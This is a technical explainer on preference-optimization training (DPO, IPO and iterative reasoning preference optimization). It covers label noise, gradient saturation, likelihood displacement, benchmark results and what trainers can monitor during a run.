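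Random Bradley-Terry labels help only if the model can't memorize them. If a trainer draws one label per pair and keeps it, the pair always has the same winner, and a large model can fit that label just as it can fit one set by ranking the responses. Redrawing the labels every epoch avoids this, and so does training on the Bradley-Terry probability $p$ itself, as MMPO does with its soft labels.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that when pairs are sampled from the current policy and labeled randomly, the KL-optimal policy minimizes the loss. They also argue that using a fixed dataset shifts the minimum away from that policy. As with RSO, however, this should happen only if the data misses some responses or the model can't fit all the margins at once.

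Soft labels can be inconsistent with one another when a judge compares responses directly. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and A beats C in 75%. If the responses had Bradley-Terry scores, the first two rates would require A to beat C 90% of the time. No policy can match all three rates, and Wills and colleagues prove that the resulting excess loss remains however large the model is. Labels that the trainer computes from one reward model's scores are always consistent in this sense.

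### IPO's finite target

IPO keeps sorted labels but gives the loss a finite target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO's objective as the policy's expected win rate against a given sampling distribution, minus a KL penalty, and says IPO was meant to reduce overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Win rates can't exceed 1, so the optimum stays finite even if one response always wins.

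The size of the target follows from a case with only two responses. Against an opponent drawn at random from the two, the better response wins 75% of the time, if a match against itself counts as half a win, and the worse one wins 25%. With $\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the optimal log-ratio difference is the gap between these win rates divided by $\beta$, or

$$\frac{0.75-0.25}{\beta}=\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

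IPO's loss is the squared distance from this target. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, so the policy should raise the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about 150. $\beta$ again sets a distance from the reference model, but the target does not depend on the reward margin, so training on D and E alone would use the same target as training on A and H alone. Training on all the toy pairs would partly correct this. The optimal difference would be 1.25 for D over E and 8.75 for A over H, although it would also be 1.25 for A over B.

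### Saturation

As implicit margins grow, easy pairs lose nearly all their gradient weight (99.5% of it at a margin of 6). The model then learns mostly from pairs it still ranks opposite to their labels, which is useful if the labels are right.

A pair with a reversed label gets more gradient weight as the model gets better at telling good responses from bad ones. Suppose 2% of the labels are reversed, and the model prefers the better response by an implicit margin of 4 on correctly labeled pairs and 2 on reversed pairs. The reversed pairs then account for half of the total gradient weight. If 10% of the labels are reversed, they account for 84%. Errors with a common cause do more damage than random ones, which partly cancel out.

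Best-versus-worst pairs have few reversed labels, but they are also easy to separate. The gradient from correctly labeled pairs therefore fades early, and the remaining errors can dominate training sooner. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further before the gradient fades. Xiao and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ for three of their four models. Soft labels limit the damage from mislabeled near-ties, whose targets are close to one half, but not from responses that the reward model confidently misjudges. IPO may make errors more harmful, because the gradient of its squared loss grows without limit as a pair gets further from its target.

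Su and colleagues recommend pairs with a wide reward margin that the policy already ranks in the same order as the reward, because DPO converges faster on them. Their theorem measures convergence by the size of the loss gradient. A small gradient can also mean that the policy has nothing left to learn from the pairs, so the result doesn't show that such pairs produce a better model. The theorem as printed also gives these pairs a smaller share than uniform sampling would, which raises the bound on the gradient. The claim of faster convergence would follow if the printed weight, which lies between 0 and 1, were above 1.

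### How the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both of them fall. To see when this happens, take one small gradient step on one pair and expand the log-probabilities to first order, as *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) does. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, the changes are proportional to

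$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2.$$

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A small step along $g^+-g^-$ changes the margin between them in proportion to $\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by −0.2 units, the rejected response's by −1.05, and the margin by +0.85. If both gradients had the same length, the step could not lower the chosen response's probability. Displacement therefore requires the gradients to be similar and the rejected response's gradient to be larger, perhaps because that response is longer.

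Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed it by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers in each run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts.

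A language model represents each word as a vector. A training step on a preference pair raises a word's log-probability in proportion to how well its vector lines up with the preferred word's vector minus the dispreferred one's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" share a component for negation. Subtracting one from the other removes much of that component, and the remainder can point toward "Yes", so training on this pair can make "Yes" more likely.

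For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). With $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\text{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=h_w\!\cdot h_l-\|h_w\|^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, and a high score predicts displacement. To test this, UltraFeedback pairs were ranked by CHES, and models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance did not predict displacement, so DCRM's preference for pairs with a low edit distance does not necessarily cause it.

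In high-CHES pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Pairing the shortest good answer with the longest bad one to control length may therefore increase likelihood displacement.

### When displacement is harmless

Some displacement is unavoidable with on-policy pairs. The log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over the reference model's samples, equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Chosen responses have a higher log-ratio than this average but can still lose probability.

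A fall in the chosen response's log-probability does not prove that training has failed. It matters more which responses have become more likely. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with the toy pool's standard deviation, and training has reached exactly the KL-optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$. On average, the log-probability of the better of two random samples would have fallen by 0.46 and that of the worse by 2.36, while that of the best of eight would have risen by 0.98. At $\beta=0.1$, even the best of eight would have fallen by about 23, because the optimal policy mostly produces responses better than anything in the pool.

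In a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO shifted probability toward harmful answers. The researchers sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used PairRM to break ties. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

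Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response also kept the refusal rate from dropping, but raised it less. Most of the high-scoring pairs consisted of two refusals or two non-refusals, which a trainer could have treated as ties and dropped without computing CHES. The usual advice to drop near-ties might therefore have prevented much of the damage. The risk from similar pairs also grows over several rounds, since a model that already answers well tends to produce pairs of similar good answers.

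Displacement remains a problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also names pairs of similar responses as a likely cause and connects displacement to worse performance in math and reasoning. Only a few of the possible responses to a math problem are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one.

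### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known remedy for reasoning tasks comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). They trained the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-chat on GSM8K, competition math problems (MATH) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). In each round, the current model writes 30 solutions to every problem, or 20 for MATH. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one, even if the reasoning is flawed.

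The trainer builds pairs by going through the lists of correct and incorrect solutions side by side, restarting a list when it runs out, until each problem has 10 pairs for GSM8K, 15 for MATH or 20 for ARC. With 27 correct solutions and 3 incorrect ones, ten pairs would contain ten different chosen responses, while each incorrect solution would be rejected three or four times. For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the correct list, so only problems without an incorrect solution dropped out.

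Each round yielded 55,000 to 60,000 pairs for GSM8K and about 75,000 for MATH. For ARC, the number fell from 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, as the model produced fewer wrong answers. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more wrong answers.

The loss adds a likelihood term for the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

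Here $|y_w|$ is the response's length in tokens. Pang and colleagues chose $\alpha=1$ after trying four values, and used $\beta=0.1$ for GSM8K. Each round starts from the previous round's model and also uses it as the reference model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
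| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Four rounds | 81.6 | – | – |

On the same first-round pairs, adding the likelihood term to DPO raised scores by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. The 2.0-point gain on ARC could be noise, since the test set has only 1,172 questions. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO did not give the same benefit. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, while DPO with the likelihood term raised them.

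Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness, since it also raised the probability of the rejected solutions. But on MATH it scored within a point of the combined loss, so the preference term seems to have contributed little there in the first round. On GSM8K, a second round with fresh samples reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 74.8% from doubling the number of first-round pairs.

The added likelihood term matters most once the pairs are saturated. For a 200-token solution, the DPO loss initially pushes the chosen response up with a coefficient of $\beta/2=0.05$, and the likelihood term adds $1/200=0.005$. The DPO coefficient shrinks as the implicit margin grows, and the two coefficients are equal at a margin of about 2.9. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 1.5, the chosen response would lose probability until the margin reached 1.1 and then start to recover. The likelihood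 term doesn't give the DPO loss a finite optimum, so training still has to stop early. Pang and colleagues chose the number of steps using 1,000 held-out GSM8K problems.

### Whether later work still needs the likelihood term

In the 2026 Ada-RS experiment, accuracy dropped sharply without the term, which suggests that the term still matters for on-policy pairs on tasks with a correct answer. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, describes iterative preference training with the plain DPO loss, but only as background, so it is weak evidence that the term has become optional.

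For general chat, the term is not required and can do harm. Meng and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues obtained large gains from on-policy pairs with plain DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that adding the term when training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback lowered one alignment measure from 9.37 to 4.25 and another from 16.77 to 8.45. Pang and colleagues had warned that their finding might not extend to responses from other models, and UltraFeedback contains such responses. Raising the likelihood of these responses also trains the model to imitate another model's style, whereas a correct solution that the model sampled itself requires no change of style.

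A trainer who builds pairs from right and wrong answers should therefore start with the term and then test removing it. In open-ended chat, starting without it makes more sense, and the trainer can add it if the answers get worse as the chosen responses lose probability.

### What to monitor

The loss and the average margin can both look good while a run is failing. Trainers often log the share of pairs that the policy orders correctly by implicit margin. Wills and colleagues call this share contextual preference accuracy and prove that it is within 10 percentage points of the best possible when the average loss is within 0.005 of its lowest possible value. But they stress that it doesn't measure the quality of the answers the model writes.

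The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses should be plotted as separate curves, preferably on held-out pairs. If both fall, the next step is to sample answers from the current checkpoint and read them. Doing this would have quickly revealed the problem with Razin and colleagues' models, which had started to comply with prompts they used to refuse.

The spread of the implicit margins is more informative than their average. A trainer can log a few percentiles and the share of the gradient weight that comes from the top 5% of pairs. If that share rises toward one half, those pairs are worth reading, since reversed labels are concentrated among them. Held-out pairs of nearly equal quality are a useful control because their margins should stay close to zero.

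Measuring KL divergence from the reference model requires sampling new answers from the policy and averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them. The training pairs can't replace these samples. If both responses in most pairs have lost probability, their average log-ratio is negative, which KL divergence can never be. When labels come from sorting responses by score, $\beta$ doesn't determine the final KL divergence, so two pairing rules with the same $\beta$ may end up at very different values. Comparing their win rates at equal KL is fairer.

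General benchmarks can reveal damage that the preference data doesn't cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained with DPO and IPO on Anthropic's HH data scored significantly lower on GSM8K, MATH and the common-sense test HellaSwag. IPO's finite target evidently didn't protect abilities outside the training pairs. Xiao and colleagues trained models on pairs drawn from each model's own samples, with the best of N responses preferred to the worst of five, and found no such loss. With 200 responses per prompt, accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge rose from 57.3% to 61.4%. Math problems are a sensible minimum for these checks, because displacement does the most harm where few answers are correct.

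One run per pairing rule is too few. Roughly one run in 18 collapsed in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. At that rate, three seeds would include a collapse only about 16% of the time, and ten seeds about 44%. A collapse also distorts the average of a small group of runs, so individual results should be reported alongside the average.
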